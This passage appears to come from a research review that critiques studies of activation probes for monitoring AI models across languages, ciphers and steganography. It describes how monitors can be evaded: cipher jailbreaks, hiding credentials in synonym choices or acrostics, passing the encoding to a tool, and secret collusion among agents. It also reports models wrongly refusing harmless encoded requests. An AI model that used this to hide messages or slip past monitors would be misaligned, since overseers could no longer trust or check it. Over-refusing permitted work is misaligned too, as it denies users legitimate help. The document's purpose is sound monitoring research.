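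Two of those translators are larger versions of the model that Balani and Panda used. The result doesn't carry over directly, because the statements were stilted, machine-generated fragments and XSTest's contrasts often depend on a noun instead of a "not". But it shows that a translation can look acceptable and still lose the difference between two opposite sentences.

### Translation quality and word fragments

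To check for bad translation, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and measured how many short character sequences they shared with the originals, a score called chrF. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored between 67 and 69 out of 100. But with hard negatives, the AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

This is decent evidence that overall translation quality isn't the whole explanation. But chrF is a crude measure of how well hard negatives are translated, because losing one decisive word changes few characters. Two languages could have the same chrF score but differ a lot in how many of these contrasts survive translation.

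Balani and Panda also calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities are related after removing the linear effect of others. With chrF held constant, a lower resource tier was still associated with a larger loss (a correlation of 0.70 on Qwen, $p = 0.04$). When they also held constant the tokenizer's fertility, the number of fragments per word, the correlation fell to 0.28 ($p = 0.47$). Fertility wasn't a significant predictor either when they controlled for chrF and resource tier.

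Nine languages are too few to separate these causes, since the languages with little training data also tend to have fragmented words. Hindi is an exception, and its results indicate that fragmentation alone doesn't destroy the signal. Qwen's tokenizer splits Hindi words about as finely as Amharic ones (5.3 and 5.2 fragments per English word), yet the AUROC fell by only 0.069 in Hindi, against 0.416 in Amharic.

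### Measuring how much of the English signal is left

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reached an even more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They worked in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with prompts that native speakers had corrected and, in a second version, adapted to local culture. For each language $\ell$ they computed the difference of means $r_\ell$ between harmful and safe prompts, and asked how much of the English difference it reproduced:

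$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}} = \cos\theta \cdot \frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}.$$

A share of 100% would mean that harmful and safe prompts in a language are as far apart along the English direction as English prompts are. At layer 16, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and in several it was negative. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%.

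However, the safe prompts came from different sources: a prompt-safety collection for English, a set of parallel English and Twi texts for Twi, and collections of everyday instructions for the other languages. Each difference therefore mixes the effect of harm with the effect of the source. Suppose harm contributes 1 unit to the difference in both languages, and the source contributes 3 units in unrelated directions. The retained share would then be $1/(1^2+3^2)$, or 10%, even though the harm signal had survived in full. Computing the same share between two English collections would show how much of the loss comes from changing the source.

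The same flaw affects the finding that literal and culturally adapted prompts point in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues subtracted the same safe average from both, so the two differences would look alike even if the model reacted quite strongly to the adaptation.

The paper also gives an example meant to show understanding without refusal, in which the Mistral model agrees in Swahili to help find a buyer for stolen goods. The main text presents the model as clearly understanding the request, but the note beside the full output describes only a limited understanding of it and no understanding of the more literal version. Cases like this are weak evidence that the model recognised harm but did not refuse.

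### Why the results disagree

Ifebi and colleagues paired each of 385 AdvBench prompts with a harmless prompt of the same structure and length, translated both, and fitted a separate probe for each language. In the three better-resourced of their four language groups, which include Swahili, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.85 from the early layers on. In Yoruba and Zulu, their AUROCs fell close to chance in the late layers.

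Four of these studies used Qwen2.5 7B and Swahili, which makes their designs easy to compare:

| Study | Harmless examples | Probe or direction from | Layer | Swahili result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Alpaca | Ten high-resource languages | 15 | AUROC above 0.85 in most languages |
| Balani and Panda, easy | Alpaca | English | 13 | AUROC 0.991 |
| Balani and Panda, hard | XSTest | English | 23 | AUROC 0.786 |
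| Ifebi and colleagues | Harmless twins | Swahili | All | AUROC at least 0.85 |
| Oppong and colleagues | A different source per language | English | 16 | Retained share −1% |

The first, second and last rows come from similar layers, so depth can't explain why they differ. The choice of measure explains some of the difference, because a retained share of 5% is compatible with an excellent AUROC if the scores in that language also vary very little. But a negative share means that harmful Swahili prompts scored lower on average than safe ones, and rescaling can't turn that into an AUROC of 0.991. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from the prompts and the different English directions they produced.

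Ifebi and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the lost signal has moved rather than disappeared. For each language, they found the direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and measured its angle to the English one. The angle was 40° to 65° for the best-resourced languages and 85° to 90°, almost perpendicular, for the rarest. Some of this is noise, since 770 prompts can't determine thousands of probe weights precisely, and two probes fitted on different English prompts wouldn't be parallel either. Still, a change in direction could explain why a probe trained on Swahili does well where one trained on English struggles.

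The twins are imperfect hard negatives because only the harmful version contains harmful words. A new probe could learn the Swahili word for "bomb" without representing harm in general. This makes the failure in Yoruba and Zulu more informative, since even the difference in vocabulary wasn't enough for a probe to succeed in the late layers. Aziz and colleagues found that detection in Yoruba was well above chance on easy negatives, so the contrast between easy and matched examples also appears in prompts from a different team.

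The answer to the dispute therefore differs by language. Calibration is a problem in nearly all languages outside the best-resourced ones, and resetting the threshold is worth doing. For Swahili and Telugu, an English probe also loses much of its ability to tell similar requests apart, though a probe fitted in Swahili may recover some of it. For Yoruba, Zulu and probably Amharic, the evidence favours a representation failure, but nearly all of it depends on machine translation. Tests on hard pairs written by native speakers would do more to resolve the dispute than further tests on translated prompts.

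### A deception probe with perfect scores

A monitor might look for deception as well as harm. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe to detect when a model lies. In the language experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions about capital cities in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. For each fact, Nyoma paired an honest answer with a lie, using a prompt that set up a fictional game to elicit the lie.

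Nyoma trained a logistic probe to detect lies in English. Instead of each activation itself, the probe received its cosine similarities to the model's activations on 48 fixed English prompts, called anchors. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in all four other languages.

The honest examples in this test were very easy to tell from the lies. Lies came with instructions for a fiction game and honest answers came with a plain question, so the probe could succeed by recognising the game. Nyoma ruled out prompt length as the cue by padding the honest prompts with neutral filler from about 43 tokens to 73, the same length as the lies. The AUROC stayed at 1.0, but the padding didn't remove the game instructions as a possible cue. Nyoma raises this objection to a related experiment on different topics, where all the lies shared one template, yet calls the result across languages evidence of a language-independent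 signature.

Some evidence suggests that the probes detect more than the template. Probes trained on the fiction game also detected lies in a bluffing game, and vice versa, with an average AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family. That is good but well short of perfect, and both games instruct the model to mislead. A harder test would run the same fiction game in each language with a character who tells the truth.

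In another experiment, Nyoma moved a probe from Qwen to the Phi-3 model. Its AUROC was 0.96 before the honest prompts were padded and close to 0 afterwards, meaning that it then ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler, so Nyoma leaves open whether the probe had been relying on prompt length or the padding itself distorted the result. In either case, the form of a prompt can strongly affect a probe meant to detect honesty.

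The direction did not work for controlling the model. Adding it did not produce a coherent lie in any of eight attempts, and subtracting it did not restore the truth in any of eight. All five languages have plenty of training data, so the experiment does not show what would happen in low-resource languages such as Swahili or Amharic.

### Detecting hallucinations

The evidence on hallucinations, false answers that a model gives without being told to deceive, includes lower-resource languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The detector was a small neural network that read the model's final layer at the first token of its answer, so it monitored text the model was writing as well as text it had read.

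The next table gives approximate averages for questions about capitals, from a detector applied to the attention module's output. All rows except the last show AUROC.

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language tested | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trained on all five languages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Trained on English only | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
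| Questions the model answered correctly | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |

The models answered far fewer questions correctly in Bengali and Urdu than in English, but the AUROC of a detector trained in the same language fell by only about a tenth. Datta and colleagues suggest that models may encode their uncertainty even in languages where their knowledge is limited.

Comparing the declines in accuracy and AUROC directly is a little misleading, because accuracy can fall to zero while a detector that guesses at random still has an AUROC of 0.5. The English-trained detector lost 35% of its AUROC in Urdu, which is a smaller decline than the one in accuracy but leaves it barely better than guessing. The detectors may also rely on how obscure a question is, since models make more mistakes about little-known places in any language.

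Training on all five languages brought the detectors back to within about 0.03 of those trained on a single language. One detector can therefore serve several languages if it is trained on labelled examples from each.

Balani and Panda cite this study as a sign that signals don't always degrade in low-resource languages, and contrast it with their own results on harm. But Datta and colleagues got the stable results by training detectors in each language, whereas the harm probes were trained only on English. A fair comparison would use the English-only row, where hallucination detection fails in Urdu about as badly as the harm probes do in Amharic.

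Nyoma's English probe detected lies about capitals in German perfectly, while Datta and colleagues' English hallucination detector scored only 0.62 on German questions about capitals. Part of the gap may arise because their detector read the last layer. The hallucinations were probably also harder to detect, because they looked just like correct answers, while the lies came with a recognisable set of instructions.

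## Ciphers: a probe can only see what the model can decode

Ciphers allow a sharper test than languages of how much a probe depends on the model's ability to decode a prompt. A model with little training data in Amharic may extract only some of the meaning of an Amharic prompt, but it extracts none from a prompt in a cipher it can't decode. Researchers can also teach a model a new cipher and apply the same probe before and after, which they can't easily do with a whole language.

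Interest in the subject began with attacks on chatbots. *Jailbroken* (2023) and *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) showed that safety training did not always extend to encoded requests that a capable model could read. *Jailbroken* argues that this happens because a model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does.

### Which ciphers a model can read

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested several chat models on harmless ciphered text and concluded that they decode only the encodings that occur in their pretraining data. The models struggled with one cipher that is simple for a person but is rare in training text and increased the number of tokens almost eightfold.

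Small open models can read very few ciphers. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues asked two of them to write out the plain text of requests in 19 encodings. Llama 3.1 8B failed every time on 12 of the encodings, and Mistral 7B on 14. None of the open models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode ROT-13. Writing in a cipher is also hard. Fang and Marks couldn't prompt four open models, including DeepSeek-R1, to write legible ROT-13, although Claude 3.5 Haiku could. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current models can probably read more ciphers.

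The effect on a probe follows from the formula used earlier for languages, with cipher $C$ in place of the language and an extra term for surface features $s(x)$, such as length:

$$w^\top h_C(x) = \alpha_C\, w^\top m(x) + w^\top b_C + w^\top s(x).$$

If the model can't decode the cipher, the strength of the meaning signal, $\alpha_C$, is close to zero. The shift $b_C$ doesn't affect the ranking, so any ranking comes from surface features and doesn't reflect understanding.

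If the model can decode the cipher, meaning should appear in the middle layers, as it does for other languages. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, probes on most of the middle layers worked about equally well, and performance fell only near the start and end of the network.

### One probe, before and after

Xuanli He and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained a linear probe on unciphered examples to detect conversations about biological weapons. The probe read Llama 3.1 8B's attention outputs at every layer and token. For each of five ciphers, they then trained a version of the model on ordinary chatbot conversations in that cipher. They applied the original probe, without retraining it, to ciphered conversations in both the original model and the version that had learned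 the cipher.

| Type of cipher | AUROC before learning | AUROC after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Character codes | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Number pairs | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Letter substitution | 0.615 | 0.987 |
| Letter reordering | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Letter swapping | 0.642 | 0.989 |

On plain text, the AUROC was 0.999. Three other probe designs gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67 before the model learned the cipher and 0.96 to 0.99 afterwards. The paper's headline figure of 0.9885 is close to its best result, and the AUROC was somewhat lower on the hardest cipher.

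Fine-tuning changed the model but not the probe, so the model's new ability to read the cipher most likely caused the improvement. However, fine-tuning could also have affected the activations in some other way. Testing the fine-tuned model on a cipher it hadn't learned would help rule this out.

The loss compared with plain text is larger than it looks from the AUROCs. He and colleagues reported only AUROCs for the ciphers, but we can estimate detection rates by assuming that scores for harmful and harmless conversations follow normal curves with equal spread. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor would then catch about 98% of harmful conversations with the plain-text AUROC of 0.999, but about 64% and 82% with the cipher AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.989. Even these rates assume that the operator sets a new threshold for each cipher.

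Translation reduced probe performance much less in the same study. A probe trained only on English had an AUROC of 0.9988 on English conversations and 0.9966 on non-English ones, without any extra training of the model.

### Did the harmless conversations use the cipher too?

The result would mean less if only the harmful conversations were in cipher. He and colleagues say they applied each cipher to the text of the user's turns. They don't restrict this to harmful conversations, but they don't explicitly say they encoded the harmless ones.

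The scores from before the model learned the ciphers suggest that the harmful and harmless conversations were both in cipher. If only the harmful ones had been, the AUROC would have measured how differently the probe reacted to gibberish and English. Strings of numbers and scrambled letters would probably have shifted the scores by different amounts, perhaps even in different directions. Instead, all 20 combinations of probe and cipher gave an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.67, which fits two groups of enciphered text that differed slightly in some surface feature.

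Even if the harmless conversations were in English, the probe had no ciphered training examples from which it could learn to associate ciphers with harm. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the probe responds to content.

It is less clear how difficult that content was to classify. The plain-text AUROC of 0.999 indicates that the researchers used the easier of their two biological test sets, whose harmless examples are ordinary chatbot conversations rather than conversations about biology, as in the harder set. In plain text, the same probe scored 0.960 on the easier set and 0.683 on the harder one, measured by a version of the AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. A probe might therefore distinguish harmful content from ordinary conversation in a learned cipher, but still confuse a ciphered request for a weapon with a harmless ciphered question about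 biology.

### When a probe seems to work on an unreadable cipher

Zhang and colleagues found that a less careful experiment can make a probe appear to detect harm in text the model can't read. They fitted probes in two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which classify requests as safe or unsafe. For each model, they fitted the probes on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones about the same topics, then applied them unchanged to all 200 requests in each of the 19 encodings.

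An ordinary significance test suggested that the probes worked on 17 encodings in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard. But the researchers' decoding tests had used close relatives of these guards, which could read at most seven and five of the encodings. If the guards had the same limits, at least ten of the results in Llama Guard and seven in WildGuard were false positives. The researchers added stricter checks one at a time:

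| Checks applied | Encodings left in Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left in WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Also account for request length | 6 | 7 |
| Also beat the scores on undecodable text | 4 | 4 |
| Also test only on requests not used for fitting | 3 | 4 |

The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and the encodings preserved this difference. Ranking requests by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654. Length could therefore easily produce the AUROCs of about 0.6 that He and colleagues found before training, so those scores are not evidence of partial understanding.

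The last check was for memorisation. A probe that has seen a harmful request in plain text may recognise the same request when it is encoded, without detecting harm in general. When Zhang and colleagues tested only on new requests, their highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. Memorisation is less likely to explain the results of He and colleagues, who tested their probe on separate datasets.

The encodings that passed the checks in both guards replaced letters with look-alike characters, put invisible characters between letters, or reversed the word order. None of these is a true cipher. Zhang and colleagues classify the true ciphers as unmeasured because a linear probe at one layer and token can miss information that the model holds in another form. The results are consistent with the decoding condition, but they don't prove that the guards represented nothing.

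A model can read some encodings, such as look-alike characters, but less easily than plain text, and a probe can be less accurate on them. In Llama Guard, a probe had an AUROC of 0.935 on new plain requests and 0.845 on new requests in look-alike characters. Under the same assumption about normal curves, the best possible catch rate at 1% false alarms would fall from about 43% to 19%, a loss of more than half the catches.

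Harmful requests may be even harder to detect in some formats that models can read. *HARC* reports that harmful requests wrapped in computer code activated neither the harmfulness direction nor the refusal direction, although chat models generally read code well. A probe therefore works only if the model can decode the request, but it may still fail when the model can.

### Monitoring models that customers have fine-tuned

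Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a private copy of a model, and a malicious customer could teach the copy a secret code. Youstra et al. built the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to test monitors meant to detect such copies. They used Llama 3.1 70B because smaller models, including the 8-billion-parameter version, reasoned poorly in cipher. He et al. nevertheless detected harm in ciphers with the 8-billion-parameter version, so representing what a request is about may take less skill than reasoning in the cipher.

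The CIFR probe read the activation at the last token in layer 32. Youstra and colleagues trained it on activations from several fine-tuned copies of the model, some tuned for ordinary tasks and others for answering harmful requests in a cipher. They compared it with three text monitors: OpenAI's moderation service, a Claude model, and the fine-tuned copy itself judging whether its input was safe. The table shows the share of harmful prompts caught in three ciphers that weren't in the probe's training data.

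| Monitor | New version of a known cipher | Message hidden in poetry | New family of cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Claude | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| The copy itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Moderation service | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

Claude and the copy did slightly better than the probe on visibly scrambled text. This isn't surprising, because their instructions told them to reject encoded messages, which they could do without decoding them. The probe did clearly better on poetry, where the text looked innocent, but it had been trained on a similar poetry cipher, so the disguise wasn't entirely new.

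The probe also raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts, though none of these prompts were in cipher. It flagged at most 0.4% of the prompts in each of seven collections, while Claude flagged 17% in one of them and the copy 14%.

This gap makes the catch rates hard to interpret. All of CIFR's ciphered prompts were harmful, and they ran on model copies fine-tuned to answer harmful requests in cipher. The harmless prompts were in plain text and ran on copies fine-tuned for ordinary tasks. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting harm, the cipher or the effects of fine-tuning. The probe's success on poetry makes it unlikely that it only detected unreadable text, but it could still have detected decoding or the effects of fine-tuning.

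Youstra and colleagues chose not to define what counts as harmless use of a maliciously tuned model. A provider may not mind, because few honest customers need a secret code and an alarm for any cipher could be useful. But such an alarm would detect encoding rather than harm. The researchers could easily have tested which of the two their detector responds to, since they already had harmless ciphered prompts from teaching the models each cipher.

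### What harmless encoded text can reveal

Testing only on harmful text can be badly misleading, as refusals show. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models on harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topics, first in plain text and then in look-alike characters. (Some of these researchers also worked on *Unread or Unenforced?*) The table shows how often each model refused.

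| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama no longer distinguished harmful encoded requests from harmless ones at all, while Qwen still distinguished them fairly well. This difference is visible only when the harmless requests are included, because all four models look safe and much alike on the harmful ones alone.

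Llama refused everything partly because its encoded requests came in a template announcing that the text was encoded. When the researchers put ordinary harmless text in that template, Llama refused 83% of it. In Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the characters caused most of the loss. The effect also depended on the encoding. With a different set of unusual characters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

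These results show that a system can catch nearly 100% of harmful ciphered prompts without being able to recognise harm. They also show that a test should include harmless text in both the same cipher and the same template. The results concern refusals, not probes, so they don't show that the CIFR probe reacted to the cipher.

### Why plain-text training worked in one study and failed in the other

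The probe from He and colleagues was trained only on plain text and transferred well to ciphers that the model had learned. Youstra and colleagues also trained a probe on plain text, but it did poorly on ciphers outside its training data until they added one family of ciphers to that data. The models in both studies had learned the ciphers, so the difference can't be due to whether the model could decode them.

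The studies used different measures, which alone could explain the conflict. He et al. reported AUROC, and Youstra et al. reported accuracy at a threshold. On a test set of only harmful prompts, accuracy equals the catch rate, which falls whenever the cipher lowers all the scores, even if AUROC stays the same.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the catch rate at the old threshold fell from 95% to 20%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.983. If a cipher caused a similar change, one researcher could report that a probe transfers almost perfectly and another that it fails, and both would be right. The published results don't show whether this happened. He and colleagues gave no catch rates for the ciphers, and Youstra and colleagues had no harmless ciphered prompts, so they couldn't compute an AUROC within a cipher.

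If a shift is the main cause, adding a cipher family may help partly through recalibration, because a few ciphered examples would teach the probe that ciphered text scores lower in general. But all of those examples were harmful, so the probe could also have learned to treat the cipher itself as a sign of harm. Either change would raise the catch rate on other ciphers, but only the second would cause false alarms on harmless ciphered text.

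Several other differences could have contributed:

- The CIFR probe read one token at one layer, while He and colleagues' probe read every token at all layers and combined the scores. A signal missing from the last token could still appear elsewhere.
- He and colleagues looked for one narrow kind of harm in conversations that averaged about 3,000 tokens. CIFR used short requests for many kinds of harm, which gave its probe less text to work with.
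- The models in He and colleagues' study learned each cipher from ordinary conversations. CIFR's models also learned to answer harmful requests, which may have changed how they represent harm at the end of a prompt.

The last explanation fits Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can weaken a probe's signal at the end of the prompt while leaving it nearly intact a few tokens earlier. Applying the same probe at several token positions in both kinds of fine-tuned model would test this directly.

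Evidence from a related problem suggests that the signal can also change direction. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) studied malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, and used a direction in the model's activations to stop the agent from following them. This worked on direct and paraphrased attacks but was less effective on obfuscated ones, where the direction separated attacks from harmless material less well. A new direction estimated from obfuscated examples recovered part of the effect.

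### What a hundred harm directions mean

A change of direction would be easier to understand if models represented harm along many directions at once. In the repeated-probing experiment described earlier, Youstra and colleagues found about 100 perpendicular directions that each predicted the labels almost perfectly. They conclude that models represent harm in a subspace with many dimensions, and that a single probe may miss harm that appears along other directions.

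The experiment has the same weakness as the rest of CIFR. The harmful examples were in cipher and came from maliciously tuned models, so some of the 100 directions may separate ciphers from plain text or one group of models from another. Those differences could easily affect many dimensions. Repeating the procedure with harmful and harmless text in the same cipher, on the same model, would give a better estimate of how many directions distinguish harmful from harmless text.

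Even with perfect labels, 100 predictive directions wouldn't have to mean 100 separate representations of harm. A probe needs only a small part of the difference between two groups if scores along its direction vary very little. Suppose that each probe's direction lies 85° from the average difference that remains. Removing that direction before fitting the next probe leaves a fraction $\sin 85^\circ \approx 0.996$ of the difference, and after 100 rounds the remaining share is

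$$(\sin 85^\circ)^{100} \approx 0.68.$$

About two-thirds of the original difference would remain for the next probe, so the long series of successful probes could reflect one broad difference that each probe captured only in part.

To test whether the directions also affected behaviour, Youstra and colleagues added them to the model's activations. Adding enough of the first direction made the model answer a request about hacking that it normally refused, but did not meaningfully change its response to a harmless request about cybersecurity. But *subtracting* the same direction at similar strength also made the model answer the hacking request. If the direction simply represented harm, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. Any large change to the activations may just have disrupted the model's refusal mechanism. Adding random directions of the same size could test this.

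The redundancy still matters for monitoring, whatever its origin, because many different probes can fit plain English equally well. Training examples in cipher are needed to tell which of them also work on enciphered text. Like the training examples in other languages, these should include harmless text.

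## Detecting that a model is hiding a message in its output

Unlike a cipher, steganography produces no visibly scrambled text, so a monitor needs other evidence. It could look for signs that the model is encoding something, try to recover the hidden message, or assess whether the message is harmful. A monitor that does one of these may fail at the others. For example, a monitor that detects encoding could flag a birthday poem containing a harmless acrostic. A probe trained on bomb-making requests would probably miss a customer's password hidden in a polite email, because leaking the password does damage but the password itself isn't harmful text.

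### Why a harm probe has little to go on

A model usually has several good ways to continue a sentence. An email can say that a meeting went "well" or "smoothly", and if two parties have agreed that one word means 0 and the other means 1, the choice between them carries one bit. A choice among $n$ equally suitable wordings carries $\log_2 n$ bits, so 32 two-way choices can encode a four-character password at eight bits per character. Every version of the email is innocuous, and they all mean nearly the same thing.

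The visible meaning of such a reply gives a harm probe nothing to react to. The probe's training examples also contained no hidden messages, so nothing in training made it respond to one, even if the hidden message is a recipe for a weapon. (The CIFR probe did catch harmful requests hidden in poetry, but its training data included a similar poetry cipher.)

Monitors that read only the text also struggle. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 hiding methods and 60 countermeasures, and describes a shift from rules of thumb towards methods with provable security. In theory, a sender can make a hidden message impossible to detect from the text alone, as Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* This is the main reason to look at activations, since a model that encodes the message itself has to compute the encoding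 internally.

### A probe for the act of encoding

Revankar and colleagues designed their monitor, MIRAGE, to detect only encoding. They used nine families of encoding, with 100 to 200 training examples for each. In the negative examples, the model answered an ordinary question, while in the positive ones the prompt told it to encode a given string and append the result. Some families, such as the Caesar cipher, produce visibly scrambled text, while others, such as acrostics and chains of synonyms, leave the text readable. The probe reads activations from late layers at every token the model generates.

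To test whether the probe could detect an unfamiliar encoding, the researchers trained it on eight families and tested it on the ninth, then repeated this for each family. Across eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, the mean AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000. Mistral 7B had the lowest mean, and its errors were all in a few families:

| Family left out of training | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
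|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Word lengths | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Synonym chain | 0.986 | 0.892 |
| Acrostic | 0.989 | 0.873 |
| Narrative paraphrase | 0.997 | 0.762 |

The weak families all hide the message in readable prose, which is the case that matters most for steganography. Revankar and colleagues suggest that Mistral represents "choosing words to embed a meaning" in much the same way as ordinary writing. Under the same normal-curve assumption as before, an AUROC of 0.762 would let a monitor catch only about 9% of such messages at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 94% for an AUROC of 0.997. The reported mean of 0.975 also looks a little high, since the nine published figures for Mistral average 0.947.

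Transfer to a new family is possible because the families share part of their signal. For each family $s$, the researchers computed the difference $v_s$ between the average activations with and without encoding. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average cosine between two of these differences was 0.40. Suppose that each one is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an unrelated part $u_s$ of fixed length. Then

$$\cos(v_s, v_t) = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2} = 0.40,$$

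and the shared part has $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$ of the length of the whole. A probe that used only the shared part would keep about 63% of the separation. That would shrink a gap of 4 standard deviations to 2.5, and the AUROC would fall only from 0.998 to 0.96.

### Encoding or the instruction to encode?

The shared part may not be the act of encoding, because positive examples from every family also had an instruction to encode in the prompt and an extra string in the reply. Leaving a family out of training doesn't remove either cue.

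An instruction in a model's context can greatly affect how well a probe works. Mohsin and Rahman studied probes that detect secret collusion among several AI agents, and added agents that were told to collude but refused. A published type of probe, which had looked almost perfect, couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers as negative examples separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the agents' context.

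MIRAGE does better on a similar check. When a model refused an instruction to encode a credential (a password or access key), the probe's score stayed below 0.05, far under the alarm threshold of 0.307. The largest Qwen model refused most of 1,266 such instructions, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.640 over all of them but 1.000 on the 35 replies where the model complied. So the instruction alone doesn't trigger the probe. The extra string might, and a control in which the model appends an unencoded string would test this.

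It is less clear how much the activations reveal beyond the text itself. Six simple statistics of the reply, such as its length and its share of digits, had an AUROC of 0.816 on unfamiliar families. A text classifier averaged 0.846, though it fell to 0.295 on its worst family. In the closest comparison, the researchers fed completed replies back into Qwen2.5 7B and trained a probe on the resulting activations. The AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.997 for activations recorded while the model was writing. Revankar and colleagues attribute the difference to generation, but while writing, the model could also draw on the prompt, including the instruction and the unencoded string. Feeding the prompt back in along with the reply would show how much of the advantage came from the prompt.

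### When the model hands the encoding to a tool

An agent can encode a password by calling a tool, such as a program that runs code. The model itself then never computes the encoding, so a probe that detects this computation will miss the hidden password.

For this case, MIRAGE applies the same probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies. Revankar and colleagues report that the score there is high when the model is about to encode text itself and low when it is about to use a tool to do so. MIRAGE therefore treats either a low score before the reply or a high score during it as a warning.

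The test of the combined score used 126 scenarios in which a Qwen2.5 7B agent had credentials in its instructions and access to tools such as email, files and web search. In 81 scenarios, an attacker tried to make the agent leak a credential in encoded form, and the other 45 were harmless. The score during the reply had an AUROC of 0.677, the score before the reply 0.913, and the two combined 0.918. Adding the score during the reply raised the AUROC by only 0.005, so nearly all of the combined result comes from the prompt.

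The paper compares this 0.918 with 0.518 for a detector that reads only the output, but the comparison is misleading. The 0.518 comes from a different test, on 1,266 injection attempts and 1,050 ordinary replies, and from a weak detector based on perplexity (how improbable a text is according to a language model). In that test, measuring the share of digits in a reply scored 0.874. MIRAGE scored higher, with 0.969 on Qwen2.5 7B, but by a much smaller margin than the paper's comparison suggests.

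A breakdown of the 81 attacks raises a further doubt about what the score before the reply measures:

| Agent's response | Attacks | Flagged by the score during the reply | Flagged by either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 54 | 31 | 50 |
| Refused | 27 | 0 | 19 |

The monitor caught 50 of the 54 successful attacks, which is a good result, but it also flagged 19 attacks that the agent refused. It flagged all 19 because of the score before the reply, even though an agent that is about to refuse isn't about to hand anything to a tool. The monitor flagged 60 attacks in total because of that score, but only 43 attacks asked for a tool to do the encoding. So at least 17 attacks that asked the agent to encode the credential itself must have received a low score, where the theory predicts a high one.

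The likely reason is that the experiments compared attacks with harmless requests, not encoding with delegation. Attacks averaged 0.11 and harmless scenarios 0.62, and many of the harmless ones also called for a tool, such as to calculate Fibonacci numbers. The score may simply distinguish suspicious prompts from ordinary ones. That would be useful in a monitor, but it would differ from the paper's finding.

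Revankar and colleagues did rule out one shortcut. In a smaller set of 20 malicious and 20 harmless tool requests, a probe had a perfect AUROC even on the raw token vectors that enter the first layer, which can't reflect any other part of the prompt, because the two groups ended in different words. When they gave every prompt the same ending, the AUROC at that point fell to chance (0.5), while later layers stayed above 0.96, even after both groups also contained credentials. But the requests still differed. A fuller test would ask the model to encode both harmless strings and credentials, sometimes by itself and sometimes with a tool.

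The harmless scenarios also have to resemble the attacks. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which describes another probe for leaked credentials, measures false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts matched to the attacks by task, including legitimate requests to use tools. The MIRAGE test has only 45 harmless scenarios, too few to measure how the monitor would perform at a 1% false-alarm rate, because a single false alarm is a rate of 2.2%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 76% of the attacks.

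### Harmless encoding

People have many ordinary reasons to ask about encodings. Programmers use Base64 to attach files to emails, teachers explain the Caesar cipher, and some people like acrostics. Revankar and colleagues measured how often MIRAGE raised an alarm on harmless tasks of this kind:

| Model | Mean AUROC on unfamiliar encodings | False alarms on harmless encoding tasks |
|---|---|---|
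| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.997 | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.975 | 18.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 1.000 | 100% |

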